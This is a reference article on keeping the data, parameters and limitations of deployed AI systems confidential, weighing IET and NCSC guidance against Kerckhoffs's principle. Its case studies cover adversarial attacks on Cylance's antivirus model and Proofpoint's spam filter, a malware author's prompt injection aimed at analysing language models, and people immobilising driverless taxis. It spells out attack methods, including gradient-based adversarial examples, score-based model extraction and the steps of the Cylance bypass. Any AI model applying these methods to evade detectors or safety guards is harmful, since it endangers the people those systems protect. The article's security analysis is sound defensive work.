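# Keeping the training data, parameters and design of a deployed AI system confidential, and how known limitations are exploited

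## What must be kept confidential, and the argument for it

Keeping a deployed AI system confidential means that only authorised people have access to information about it, including its training data, parameters and design, how it behaves in a given situation, and where it performs badly. Companies already withhold much of this information because competitors would like to have it. Safety engineers also want it withheld because a person who knows how a system fails can make it fail, and some systems protect people from harm. Engineers call these systems safety-related. Examples include machine guards, train-protection systems and automatic braking in cars.

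For at least some items on the list, the advice to keep them secret conflicts with an old rule of computer security that designers should assume the enemy already knows how the system works.

### A camera that guards a machine

In an invented example, a camera is mounted above a robot arm in a factory. Several times a second, a computer beside the arm runs the latest image through a model, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is that a person is in the danger zone. When the score passes a threshold, the arm stops. In *Safe use of AI on the edge*, Lenton expects AI to operate emergency stops and machine guards in factories and power plants.

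The camera's training data are the images the model learned from, each with a label ("person", "no person") and perhaps a finer category such as standing, kneeling or half hidden. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that the training process set. A small vision model has a few million of them, all in one file on the computer. Design details cover everything else about how the developers built the system: the architecture, the training method, the software libraries, the threshold value, and any exceptions, such as a strip along the left edge of the image that the software ignores because a conveyor belt moves there.

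Expected behaviour is what the developers intend the system to do, including when it is unsure. For example, this camera stops the arm if something covers the lens. A limitation is a kind of input or situation in which the system is known to perform badly or not at all; suppose this camera often misses people who kneel. An operating constraint is a rule or boundary the system must respect, such as not restarting until somebody presses the reset button.

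Some of these items would stay secret much longer than others if nobody guarded them. Nobody can read a robot arm's several million parameters by looking at it, but anyone who stands next to it for ten minutes learns that it stops when they step forward, and someone who works beside it for a few shifts will probably discover the kneeling problem too.

### Why confidentiality comes third and still counts

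Information security has three aims, often called the CIA triad: confidentiality, integrity and availability. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use the standard definitions in their draft on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282 (*Artificial intelligence*). Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that an authorised person or machine can access and use something on demand.

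For the camera, integrity fails if someone swaps the parameter file for one that never reports a person, and availability fails if the computer hangs and the stop signal comes two seconds late. Either failure can hurt somebody immediately. Leaking the parameters doesn't change how the camera works, so it still stops the arm as before. The leak causes harm only if someone reads the file, works out how to exploit it, and does so.

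This is a good reason to rank the aims in the same order as *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body based in London. A working group from industry and government wrote it for senior managers who are not AI specialists. The guidance gives only its year of publication, but it was probably out by mid-September 2024, because an article by Lenton calls it new and announces a webinar on 18 September as upcoming.

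The IET writes that integrity and availability matter most in safety applications because the safety function depends on them directly. It still includes confidentiality, both to prevent unauthorised access to the system and to stop vulnerabilities, especially those that affect safety, from becoming widely known. Someone who gains unauthorised access can also alter the model or switch it off. The second reason, which treats secrecy itself as a safety measure, is the disputed one.

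### The IET's list, from design to scrapyard

Section 7.2 of the guidance covers each stage of the system's life. At the design stage, the IET wants the organisation to protect all details of the design and the data sets. These include the AI frameworks (the toolkits with which developers build models), the training methods, the data libraries, the inputs, the model parameters and any rules or conventions that the system follows. Malicious users who learn these details could degrade the system by feeding it input that they know it will misclassify. In the camera example, an attacker could use the names of the frameworks and the architecture to guess which ready-made model the developers started from. The exception for the conveyor belt would be more useful to the attacker, because it leaves a path along which a person can walk up to the arm unseen. The section names no particular means of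 protection for this stage.

Data on the system's performance and details of the data sets, including their categories, must be protected during training and for the rest of the system's lifetime. Managers like to publish performance data, but a test report that breaks the results down by posture, with a good figure for standing people and a poor one for kneeling people, lets an attacker rank the system's weak points. The categories can also reveal weaknesses, because if none exists for people on ladders, the model has perhaps seen few of them.

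The IET goes into most detail on operation and maintenance. Everyone who works on the system has to understand why secrecy matters, and has to treat the system's details, specification and performance as "strictly confidential". Here the guidance does name its means:

- Access control: only people whose identity the system has established (authentication) and who have permission (authorisation) may use it, on site or remotely, with stricter checks for those who can modify it.
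- A limit on how much anyone can learn from access that they should not have had.
- Non-disclosure agreements, contracts that bind people not to reveal what they know, where necessary.
- Careful selection and training of the people who operate and maintain the system, which the IET adds in its section on maintenance.

Test data must also be kept confidential. The IET's reason is that someone who learns a system's expected behaviour, limitations or constraints could use them to "trigger unexpected performance".

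Organisations are most likely to forget the retirement stage. A scrapped camera still holds a copy of the model, and probably stored images of recognisable workers. The IET wants the owner to remove the data and clean the hardware. It says that if "version 1" or parts of it turn up on eBay, every other version 1 still in service becomes less secure, and so perhaps do later versions that share its specification. The same holds for a leak at any stage, because all units of one specification have the same weaknesses, and a method that fools one camera will fool the others.

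Confidentiality would not prevent the guidance's own example of exploitation, in which a pedestrian walks in front of an autonomous car knowing that it will stop. The car's behaviour comes from the rules of its domain, and the IET names the UK Highway Code, a public document, as a source of such rules. Access controls cannot hide what the law requires of a car, and a car that surprised people by not stopping would be worse.

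The other difficulty is that the adversary may be an authorised user. In a factory, the person most likely to defeat a guard may well be the operator, who has a quota to meet and is sick of the arm stopping. Yet elsewhere in its guidance the IET calls it critical that users know what the system can and cannot do and where nobody has tested it, and suggests a safety manual or data sheet to tell them. Together, the two pieces of advice mean keeping limitations secret from outsiders while telling the people in the building. This is easy for the parameters, since no operator needs them, but the kneeling problem has to be explained to a few dozen people in the hope that none of them passes it on.

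### What other guidance asks for

The IET draws this advice partly from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on the subject, and refers readers to its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). One of the document's themes is "minimise an adversary's knowledge", a phrase the IET repeats in its closing list of recommendations. The NCSC reasons that attacks often begin with reconnaissance, and that details of performance, architecture and training data are useful to an attacker at that stage.

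Section 7.2 of the IET's guidance, however, leaves out the NCSC's advice to weigh the benefits of sharing against the risks. The NCSC concedes that openness can help everyone who uses machine learning, and points out that details of many models in operation may already be public. The NCSC's later revision, *Machine learning principles*, keeps this balance and adds that operators should give outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities and should consent to security researchers publishing them. It is hard to do that and also keep all limitations strictly confidential for the life of the system.

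The international standards bodies ISO and IEC treat the matter mainly as an engineering problem. Their technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), has a clause on resilience to malicious inputs and another on protecting data and parameters, which it lists among the ways to make an AI component more reliable. The report is not binding. *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, from the certification firm Nemko Digital, explains that a technical report provides information and does not set requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation. The title of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, indicates that it will contain requirements. Part 3, which gives examples of application, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026.

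The draft prEN 18282 is closer to law, because it is meant to support the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act for high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC define a confidentiality attack as one that extracts, infers or reconstructs sensitive information about training data, parameters or proprietary behaviour, and note that such attacks work through outputs that anyone with access can observe. The draft has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control these attacks. Its chapter on testing includes a clause on what a tester should assume the attacker knows, which the IET's section on confidentiality leaves out.

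The draft went out for comment on 7 May 2026, and DIN took public comments on the German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), until 15 July. The catalogue lists a publication date of 12 January 2027. The draft may change little before then, because an exceptional measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets AI standards skip the final vote if the comment stage goes well. Comments are then held for the next version.

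### What knowledge is worth to an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often only slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. CEN-CENELEC give the example of an artificial noise pattern that misleads an image recogniser. How hard it is to make one depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's parameters and design, while one with black-box access sees only the outputs for inputs they choose. The NCSC call these "open box" and "closed box" and treat them as the ends of a scale, which is right, since most real attackers know something about the model.

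The difference is partly arithmetic. Write s(x) for the score that the camera's model gives to an image x, and suppose that an attacker wants to push the score below the threshold while a person is in the picture. With the parameters in hand, the attacker can compute the gradient of s, which tells for every pixel whether making it brighter raises or lowers the score. One simple recipe then changes every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers it:

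x′ = x − ε · sign(∇s(x))

That takes one calculation, on the attacker's own computer, and nobody at the factory notices anything.

Without the parameters, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by experiment. The crudest way is to change one pixel, look at the new score, and go on to the next. An image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 of them, so each step of the attack takes about that many queries. Cleverer methods need far fewer, but each query to a robot arm may still require a person to stand in front of it in a patterned jacket. A displayed score such as 0.62 gives an attacker much more information than seeing only whether the arm stops, which is why the NCSC recommend giving ordinary users only the required output and keeping the detailed values for trusted maintainers.

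An attacker who cannot see inside the model can build or obtain a substitute, develop an adversarial example against it, and try that example on the real model. These transfer attacks work better the more the two models have in common, and the NCSC single out the case in which both derive from the same public parent model. A design document that names the parent can therefore give an attacker much of the advantage of white-box access. Buying a second-hand camera that runs the model can also help, because the attacker can then query it for as long as they like.

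None of this applies to the kneeling problem, which a person can exploit after hearing one sentence about it from a colleague, without needing a gradient or a second-hand camera.

### The reasoning, step by step

The IET does not set its case out formally, but it comes to this:

1. A model that learned from data gets some inputs wrong, and its developers can neither list all of these nor remove them all.
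2. Design details, training data, parameters, performance figures and known limitations reveal which inputs those are, or make them quicker to find.
3. Some people would produce such inputs on purpose if they knew them.
4. In a safety-related system, a wrong output can injure someone.
5. Access control, contracts and careful disposal can keep the information from those people.

It follows that organisations should keep the information confidential for as long as any unit of the same specification is in use.

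The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. How far the second is true varies widely between items, as the gradient and the kneeling worker show. Section 7.2 supports the third with a plausible scenario but no actual incident. The fifth is the weakest because it assumes that everything on the list can be kept confidential, and the expected behaviour of a machine in a public place or on a busy factory floor cannot. The argument also needs a premise that the IET doesn't state, that secrecy prevents more harm than it causes to the people who go without the information.

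### Kerckhoffs's objection

In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published an essay listing six requirements for a good military cipher. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can change at will, has to stay secret. He argued that too many people know the design of a system in general use, that armies lose equipment, and that replacing a whole system takes years. Critics now call reliance on a secret design "security through obscurity".

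Later cryptographers also argued that a published design attracts outsiders who look for faults and report them, while a secret design gets that attention mostly from people who intend to exploit what they find. Applied to the camera, the objection is that if the guard would be unsafe against an attacker who has the parameters, the data and the test reports, it was unsafe all along, and secrecy only hid this from its owner.

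The obvious reply is that a model has no key that its operator can quickly replace, like a lost password. If its problem with kneeling people becomes known, the developers have to collect more images of kneeling people and retrain it. They then have to show again that the whole system is safe, because the IET wants any change with safety implications to go through an impact assessment, new tests, verification and validation. Even then, an attack on the old model may work on the new one if both were derived from the same parent model.

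This argument is right about the costs, but it supports secrecy less than it seems to. Kerckhoffs wanted secrecy to rest on the key because the key was easy to replace. A secret that nobody can replace is the worst kind to depend on, because the first leak ends the protection for good. A leak is more damaging if the model's weakness is expensive to fix, but it is no less likely, and it is quite likely when there are many identical units that may stay in service for decades.

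A narrower version of the reply survives. Kerckhoffs's principle is about what designers should rely on, and it doesn't require anyone to publish. A factory can design the guard on the assumption that an attacker knows everything and still keep the parameter file secret. The IET recommends this kind of design elsewhere, when it suggests a separate safeguarding system to keep the AI within safe bounds and warns against letting the AI interfere with the primary protection. For the arm, that could be a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when anything breaks one of them, with no model involved. With a light curtain in place, the kneeling problem is only an inconvenience. Where no such backstop is possible, secrecy gives the operator time to repair the flaw, and a good deal of time if the secret is a parameter file and the repair takes a year.

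The passwords and signing keys that protect the camera's computer, however, are keys in exactly Kerckhoffs's sense, so his principle applies to them unchanged.

### Four conditions

The following test is this reference's own analysis and comes from none of the documents above. Hiding a limitation protects people when all four of these hold:

1. Attackers cannot learn it otherwise, whether by watching the system, querying it, buying a unit or reading a public rule.
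2. It would help them, by letting them cause a failure that they could not cause before, or could cause only with much more effort.
3. The owner cannot soon repair it.
4. Those who need it, to keep themselves or others safe, still get it.

The first condition comes from the weakness in the fifth premise. If it fails, secrecy keeps the information only from people who were not looking for it, most of whom are on the owner's side. The second comes from the difference between a white box and a black box, and it is good if a backstop such as the light curtain makes this condition fail. The third is what remains of the reply to Kerckhoffs. Secrecy is useful until a patch can be released, and after that it mostly spares the owner embarrassment. The fourth is the premise that the IET left unstated. The people who need the information may include some outside the organisation, and the law may give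 them a right to it. The test also works for parameters and design details, because an attacker wants them in order to find the system's limitations.

Suppose that the camera's makers discover that a certain printed pattern on a jacket stops the model from detecting the wearer. The pattern would help someone who wanted to cause an accident, but an outsider would be unlikely to find it without the parameters or a camera to experiment on. Retraining the model and getting it approved again would take months. No worker is going to wear the pattern by chance, so only the safety engineers at each factory need to know about it. The makers can tell them under contract, and the engineers can install a light curtain. In this case, keeping the pattern confidential protects people as long as outsiders cannot buy a camera of that model.

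The kneeling problem fails the confidentiality test for two reasons. The people on the shift will discover it themselves, and a worker who has just dropped a bolt under the arm needs to know about it now.

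## Malware and spam detectors: Cylance and Proofpoint

In 2019 researchers attacked two commercial products, an antivirus program and an email filter, in the way the IET warns of. Neither product is safety-related in the way a machine guard is, although one of the malicious files in the antivirus case was WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017. Both teams published their results instead of using them, so the incidents are good evidence of what inside knowledge makes possible, but not of how many people would use it to do harm.

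### How Skylight Cyber studied the product

Antivirus programs traditionally recognise malware by signatures, pieces of code or data that analysts found in earlier samples, so the vendor has to keep sending out new ones. Cylance, which BlackBerry bought in 2019, sold an alternative, CylancePROTECT. It ran each program file through a neural network that could also recognise new malware. According to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019), the network had learned from about a billion malicious and harmless files, and Cylance retrained it only every six months or so.

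Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini run Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney. They chose Cylance because it was publicly available and had a good reputation. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) is their own account. They began by switching on the program's detailed log and found that it recorded a score for every file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Their test file, a slightly altered copy of the well-known hacking tool Mimikatz, scored −852, and Cylance correctly blocked it.

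The researchers then worked through the program's code, which they could follow even though Cylance had obfuscated it, or rewritten it to be hard for people to understand. Public talks and patent filings described the engine as an "ensemble", a group of models, and a component with that word in its name led them to the model file. Cylance had encrypted the file, but the product also contained the key, because the customer's computer needed it to run the model. At first the researchers didn't have to decrypt anything. They wrote a small program that called Cylance's own scoring component, which let them score any file in private, as often as they liked.

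The engine turned out to work in two steps. First it measured thousands of properties of a file, such as its timestamp and the number of its sections, and converted them into a list of 7,000 numbers, the features. (Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the engine looked at four million. Skylight supposes that Cylance had started with a far longer list and kept the most useful features.) Then it multiplied the list v by three tables of parameters, A, B and C, and after each multiplication applied a function f that squeezes large values into a narrow range:

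score = f(C · f(B · f(A · v)))

The first multiplication reduces 7,000 numbers to 256, the second produces another 256, and the third produces a single number between −1 and 1. That number appeared in the log multiplied by 1,000. The three tables contain about 1.9 million parameters, all stored on every customer's computer.

### The exception, and what its name gave away

The score was not always final. Cylance had added a list of a few dozen exceptions, which the code called centroids, and each exception stood for a family of programs that the engine should treat as harmless, or as malicious, whatever the score. To decide whether a file belonged to a family, the engine compared the file's features u with the stored features c of the exception:

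distance = √((u₁ − c₁)² + (u₂ − c₂)² + …)

If the distance was below a threshold, the exception overrode the model. Skylight guessed that Cylance had built this because the model had misjudged some popular programs and the developers, short of time, wanted something quicker than retraining. The factory camera's blind strip at the conveyor belt is the same kind of exception.

The researchers first thought of making malware resemble a program on the list. They soon dropped the idea because every difference counts toward the distance, so the malware would have had to match thousands of features at once, some of them very hard to change.

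The main model was easier to fool because it adds up contributions, so enough evidence on one side can outweigh the rest. Many of its features depended on strings, the pieces of readable text in a program file, and an attacker can add text to a program without changing what the program does. But the model file stored the strings only as hashes, short codes computed from the text. Nobody can read a string back out of its hash, though anyone with a guess can check it. So the researchers knew that certain strings would make a file look harmless, but not which ones.

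The researchers based their guess on the list of exceptions, where one entry was named after an online game. They reasoned that Cylance had probably retrained the model after making the exception, so that it would classify the game correctly, and that the model might have learned to give too much weight to the game's text as a sign that a file was safe. They bought the game, copied the text from its main program into their Mimikatz file, and scored it again. The score rose from −852 to 999.

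In Skylight's account, the exception could override the score but did not do so in the attack. Instead, it led the researchers to a bias in the main model. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a second model whose favourable verdicts overrode the first model's, and Vice paraphrases Ashkenazy in similar terms. Skylight's write-up is the better guide because it is first-hand and much more detailed. If it is right, deleting the exception would not have fixed the bias in the main model's parameters.

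### How much malware passed, and BlackBerry's reply

All of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019 passed once the researchers had added the game's text. They then tried 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice reports that adding the text raised the average score from −920 to 630 (on the log's scale) and that about 84% of the files passed. WannaCry went from −1000 to 545. By adding more of the same text, Skylight raised the average to 750 and the share that passed to 88.54%, or 340 files. The researchers also ran altered malware on virtual machines with the product installed, to test whether another part of the product would stop the malware once it was running, and none did.

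Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without naming the game. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed that the anti-malware component could be bypassed and promised a fix within days. By 21 July, BlackBerry (2019) had issued a second notice with a milder description, calling the problem "not a universal bypass" but a technique that worked against one anti-malware component in certain circumstances.

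This is true in the sense that 44 of the 384 files still failed to get through. Cylance's own tests found a lower success rate of 50%, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of software flaws. But an attacker with a copy of the product can test each file first and send only those that pass, so even the lower rate would do little to reassure a customer. The CERT Coordination Center also judged that the attack would take little effort at either success rate and that unsophisticated attackers could manage it.

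To repair the product, BlackBerry added checks to the parser, the software that measures the file, to detect manipulated features. It also changed the model to detect when certain features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. BlackBerry had fixed scoring in its cloud by 21 July, and customers' computers were to get the update automatically over the next few days. Ashkenazy had told Vice that a repair would be costly and complex, because the bias towards games was there to prevent false alarms, while Permeh had correctly expected it to be quick. BlackBerry's notices don't mention whether the repaired product raised more false alarms over games.

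In September the company announced the result of a test it had requested from SE Labs, which evaluates security products. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and some others, and the new version caught every variation, according to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019). The announcement omits the number of samples and covers only the business product. On 7 September Skylight reported that the attack still worked on the home edition and published the name of the game and the list of effective strings.

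### Proofpoint's scores in the headers

Proofpoint sells companies a filter that checks email for spam, phishing and malware. In 2019 the filter wrote its model's scores into each message's header, a block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Anyone with a mailbox protected by the filter could read the scores.

Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published the code for an attack that used these scores. They named it Proof Pudding and presented it in *42* (2019), a DerbyCon talk on offensive uses of machine learning, on the day Skylight released its strings. According to MITRE, they sent many emails through the filter and collected the scores from the headers. Each header contained several scores, and they used the correlations between them to pick the one that best reflected the filter's overall rating of the email's safety. That score ran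 from 1 to 999, with higher meaning safer.

They then trained a neural network to predict this score from the words in the email, ignoring their order. This gave them an imitation of the filter that they could study on their own computer without sending Proofpoint more messages. They found that words such as "calculation", "asset" and "tyson" raised the score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. "Unsub" presumably comes from the unsubscribe links in bulk mail, but "tyson" would have been hard to guess. They used these findings to write malicious emails that received good scores from the real filter.

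Pearce and Landers did not have Proofpoint's parameters or training data. Their imitation could be a worse spam filter than the original, as long as it roughly matched the original on which words count for and against an email.

The flaw is CVE-2019-20634 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of the register, rates it 3.7 out of 10, or low. Under an older rating method, it scores 4.3, or medium. These ratings seem fair for the attack alone, since an email that gets past the filter still has to fool its reader.

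### Why a score reveals more than a verdict

Detectors produce scores because, as Elastic's *Machine learning for cybersecurity* explains, a model of this type usually has no sharp line between good and bad, and its score moves smoothly from one to the other. The vendor chooses the score at which the product blocks a file or message.

Suppose a filter blocks every email that scores below 500, and an attacker's email scores 300. The attacker adds one word, and the score rises to 320. If the attacker can see only the verdict, they learn nothing, because the email is blocked both times. Adding that word would change the verdict only if the email were already within 20 points of the threshold. If the attacker can see the score, they learn how much each change helps or hurts, even while the email is still blocked, and can improve it a few points at a time.

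Scores also help anyone training an imitation of the detector. If a thousand blocked emails come with only the verdict, they all have the same label, so a model can't learn from them what makes one email worse than another. Scores rank the emails, which gives the model that information. A verdict carries at most one bit, while a score from 1 to 999 carries up to nearly ten. Outsiders can use similar arithmetic to recover parts of a language model from its answers.

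Skylight also benefited from seeing scores. After it cut the game's text down to the strings the model was looking for, some malware was still detected, but with a much better score than before. Someone who saw only verdicts would have given up on those files, but the researchers could tell they were on the right track and added more of the strings.

Some people, such as analysts deciding whether to release a blocked file, need the scores to see how close the decision was. BlackBerry's *Cylance Engine Integration Guide*, written for developers who build the engine into other software, describes one function for scoring a file and another for explaining the score. The NCSC's advice to show ordinary users only the result suits an email filter well, because the filter can strip the scores from a message before delivery and store them in the administrator's log. The advice would have done little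 for Cylance, because its scoring component ran on the customer's own machine and Skylight no longer needed the log once it could call that component directly.

### Disclosed details and weak design

One way to assign responsibility for the attack is to consider how much of it would still have worked without the disclosed detail, and how much without the weakness.

The name on the exception helped Skylight more than any other detail, mainly by saving time. Vice reports that before the researchers found the list, they had expected to search for weeks or months. Without the name, they would still have had the scoring component and the hashes, and could have automatically checked the text of a few hundred popular programs against them, so they would probably have found the same game somewhat later. The attack worked because Cylance's model let added text outweigh everything else, and the name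 would have been useless to them if it hadn't. The product also lacked an effective second check. Permeh told Vice that it did use signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence.

With Proofpoint it was mostly the other way round. Any filter that judges emails by their words is vulnerable because the sender chooses them, and spammers have padded their messages with innocent words for about as long as such filters have existed. Spammers normally have no way to find out which words work, but the headers gave Pearce and Landers one. Without the headers, they would have had only the filter's verdicts to learn from.

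In a 2025 case analysed by Check Point Research, a malware author tried to fool a detector with apparently no such help. The author used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a language model will read. The instructions were meant for any model that a security company might use to examine the file. The attack failed against some of the language models the analysts tested. The author may simply have been careless, which makes the parallel weaker than it looks. Still, someone who could run the detector on their own computer, as Skylight could, would have noticed the failure and tried a different wording.

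### Whether secrecy would have lasted

Cylance's bias clearly met the second of the four conditions for hiding a limitation, since it helped attackers a great deal. It failed the first as soon as the product went on sale, because every buyer received the model, the key and the list of exceptions. Encryption and obfuscation slowed the researchers down, but two people who describe themselves as "not AI experts" got through both. Such obstacles probably give less protection now that language models can help people read code. The security company Elastic spent a week in April 2026 testing how cheaply its engineers could generate obfuscation that would withstand Claude Opus 4.6, and writes that reverse engineering "has never been so accessible". Vendors can use the same models to obfuscate their code more thoroughly, so the outcome isn't settled, but a vendor would be unwise to count on years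 of protection.

Fixing this particular bias was better than keeping it secret, but the fix took about three days, and secrecy was useful only during that time. Skylight did withhold the name of the game. But Ashkenazy went to the press before contacting Cylance, and as SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* points out, the company had no chance to release a patch first. Skylight would have lost nothing, except perhaps some attention, by warning Cylance privately a week earlier. Publishing the strings in September is harder to defend, because home users were still exposed and the list was obviously more useful to attackers than to them. Publication may have put pressure on BlackBerry, but seven weeks of public embarrassment had evidently not been enough.

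The broader weakness will be harder to fix. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's strings and make similar attacks more laborious, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left attackers enough room to tamper. Nobody can keep this weakness secret, since researchers have been publishing on it for years. As a second line of defence, the CERT Coordination Center told customers to add other checks, for instance on the mail server or the network, and told developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning. A hospital that believed its antivirus program needed no such support was worse off for not knowing about the flaw, so the fourth condition applies here.

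The obvious repair for Proofpoint is to stop showing the scores, which is itself a confidentiality measure. Attackers could still learn something by sending emails and noting which arrive, but this would be slower, and what they learned would go out of date whenever the company retrained the model.

The company's current practice fits this reasoning fairly well. In a June 2026 model card, a public summary of how its detection systems work, Proofpoint (2026) names the general kinds of training data and describes how it tests a new model against live traffic before release. It withholds the training method "to protect proprietary detection methods" and gives no detection rates. Staff get access to data according to their role, and the company regularly retrains its models using analysts' corrections. Where it uses open-source architectures, it keeps the parameters within its own infrastructure,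 so customers have no copy of the model to analyze. Proofpoint doesn't say in the card whether the headers still contain scores.

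## Driverless taxis and the people who learned how to stop them

Skylight Cyber had a copy of the antivirus program to take apart, and Pearce and Landers could read the email filter's scores. The activists who immobilised driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023 had no technical access. They exploited the fact that the cars are designed to stop when their software is uncertain.

### The cone protests

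Two companies were running driverless cars in the city at the time: Cruise, owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates their passenger service, was about to vote on letting them carry paying passengers throughout the city at any hour. Safe Street Rebel, an anonymous group that campaigns against cars and for cycling and public transport, announced a "Week of Cone" to draw attention to the vote. In a video quoted by Fortune (2023), the group told viewers to find a traffic cone, make sure the car was empty, and gently place the cone on the bonnet.

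A reporter for Mission Local (2023) went along on the fourth night, 8 July, when four people on bicycles stopped three cars in about an hour and a half. On their best night they had stopped about ten, including the same Cruise car more than once. They tried to avoid cars with passengers, but the windows were dark, and a woman inside one Waymo swore at them. They said company crews could arrive within ten minutes to free a car.

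By August the group had carried out dozens of these "conings", according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023). Waymo then had about 100 cars on the streets at a time and Cruise up to 300 at night, so the protest never stopped more than a few per cent of them. It was far more successful as publicity, with one post getting 4.6 million views, but it didn't prevent the CPUC from approving the expansion by three votes to one. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made Cruise halve its fleet that month, but this was because one of its cars had collided with a fire engine.

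Waymo called the conings vandalism and said the activists misunderstood how the cars work, but didn't explain what the activists had got wrong. Cruise warned of congestion. SFist's *Pranksters claim they can stop self driving cars with orange cones* (2023) noted that both companies avoided confirming or denying that a cone would stop a car. Avoiding the question made no difference, because anyone with a cone could test the claim in a minute.

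### Why the car stops and what it waits for

Outsiders offered two explanations for why cones stop the cars. Mission Local wrote that the cars take cones as a sign of an emergency, while The Car Guide's *Self-Driving Car Opponents Have a New Weapon* (2023) said that a cone on the bonnet blocks the view of the cameras and laser sensors on the roof. Either or both could be right. The activists didn't need to know why their method worked, which makes it very different from an attack that depends on a model's parameters.

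In a filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) described how its cars handle uncertainty at traffic lights that have lost power. The car treats the junction as a four-way stop. Sometimes it also requests confirmation from Waymo's remote assistance staff that it is safe to go on, and it stays still until someone answers, usually soon. If an answer isn't enough to get the car moving, a crew has to retrieve it. A car stopped by a cone probably goes through much the same steps, but remote staff can't remove the cone, so the car stays there until someone comes to do it.

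The reason for designing a car this way fits in one line. Let p be the probability that driving on would hurt someone, H the harm if it did, and D the cost of standing still for a few minutes. The car should stop whenever

p · H > D

If H is a person's life and D is a short delay, even a very small p justifies stopping. Stopping is correct given the information the car has, because an unexplained object on the bonnet might mean that the car has just hit something, and a car with a blocked sensor shouldn't drive in any case.

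A prankster raises the car's estimate of p without making the street more dangerous. More seriously, the prankster also changes D. D is small on average because chance stops are rare and mostly happen in unimportant places. Someone who causes stops on purpose can choose the place and time, and can stop several cars at once. Safe Street Rebel chose to avoid bus stops and the middle of junctions, but nothing in the cars forced it to.

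Accidental stops give an idea of how large D can get. San Francisco's police and fire departments counted 55 incidents in six months of 2023 in which driverless cars got in the way of rescue work. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* (2026) describes how a Waymo blocked a road in Austin in March 2026 and delayed emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved the car.

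The companies could make their cars less cautious. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, told the US public radio network NPR, in a report carried by KQED, that open-source driving software is sometimes so conservative that it fails to drive normally when it is safe to do so. Wan had not studied the two companies' own software. But less cautious cars can also harm people. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency NHTSA complained to driverless-car companies that some cars had been driving through emergency scenes and ignoring flares and cones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). A car that had learned to ignore cones because of pranksters would drive through emergency scenes more often.

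### Crowds, bookings and a toy road sign

A car that will not drive into people cannot get away from people who surround it. The IET's example of a pedestrian who steps out knowing that the car will stop relies on the same behaviour. In February 2024, a crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown surrounded a Waymo and set it on fire, according to a report in The Independent on lawsuits over such incidents. Fortune (2025) reported that people vandalised several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025, and that Waymo withdrew its cars from the city centre. The passengers had got out before the cars were attacked. A year later, a passenger in San Francisco sat helpless in a Waymo while vandals attacked it, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*. In November 2026, police in Denver were investigating a man who trapped Waymos and threw cartons of eggs at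 them, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which cites Wired.

People can stop a driverless taxi without even going near it. In July 2025 Riley Walz, a 23-year-old software engineer, got about 50 people to order a Waymo at the same moment to a long dead-end street, which Hoodline (2025) places near Coit Tower in San Francisco, and nobody got in. Walz called it a DDoS, short for distributed denial of service, an attack in which many computers send a service so many requests that it can't serve anyone else. Waymo charged each person five dollars for not showing up, according to SFist's *50 Waymos sent to dead end SF street in prankster's DDOS attack* (2025), so the attack cost about $250. Fortune's *A San Francisco tech prankster got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026) reports that the company disabled rides until the next morning, and Bedigan (2025) makes clear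 that it did so only in the immediate area.

The attackers in this case had accounts, so Waymo could in principle limit how many cars it sends to one street or ban the people who abuse the service. Such access control doesn't work against someone who stops a car with a cone. A strict limit would also leave some real customers without a taxi. Walz supposed that his stunt looked much like the end of a big concert, when fifty people in one street really do want a taxi.

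Residents of Battleview Drive in Atlanta accidentally found another way to stop the cars. In spring 2026, up to 50 empty Waymos drove into their dead-end street between six and seven one morning, turned round and left. Complaints to the company and the state had achieved nothing, so somebody put a child's plastic road sign at the entrance to keep the cars out. Eight came in anyway and got stuck trying to turn round, according to Artvoice's *Waymo Cars Invaded An Atlanta Neighborhood And Residents Fought Back* (2026). Waymo apologised and said it had corrected the routing.

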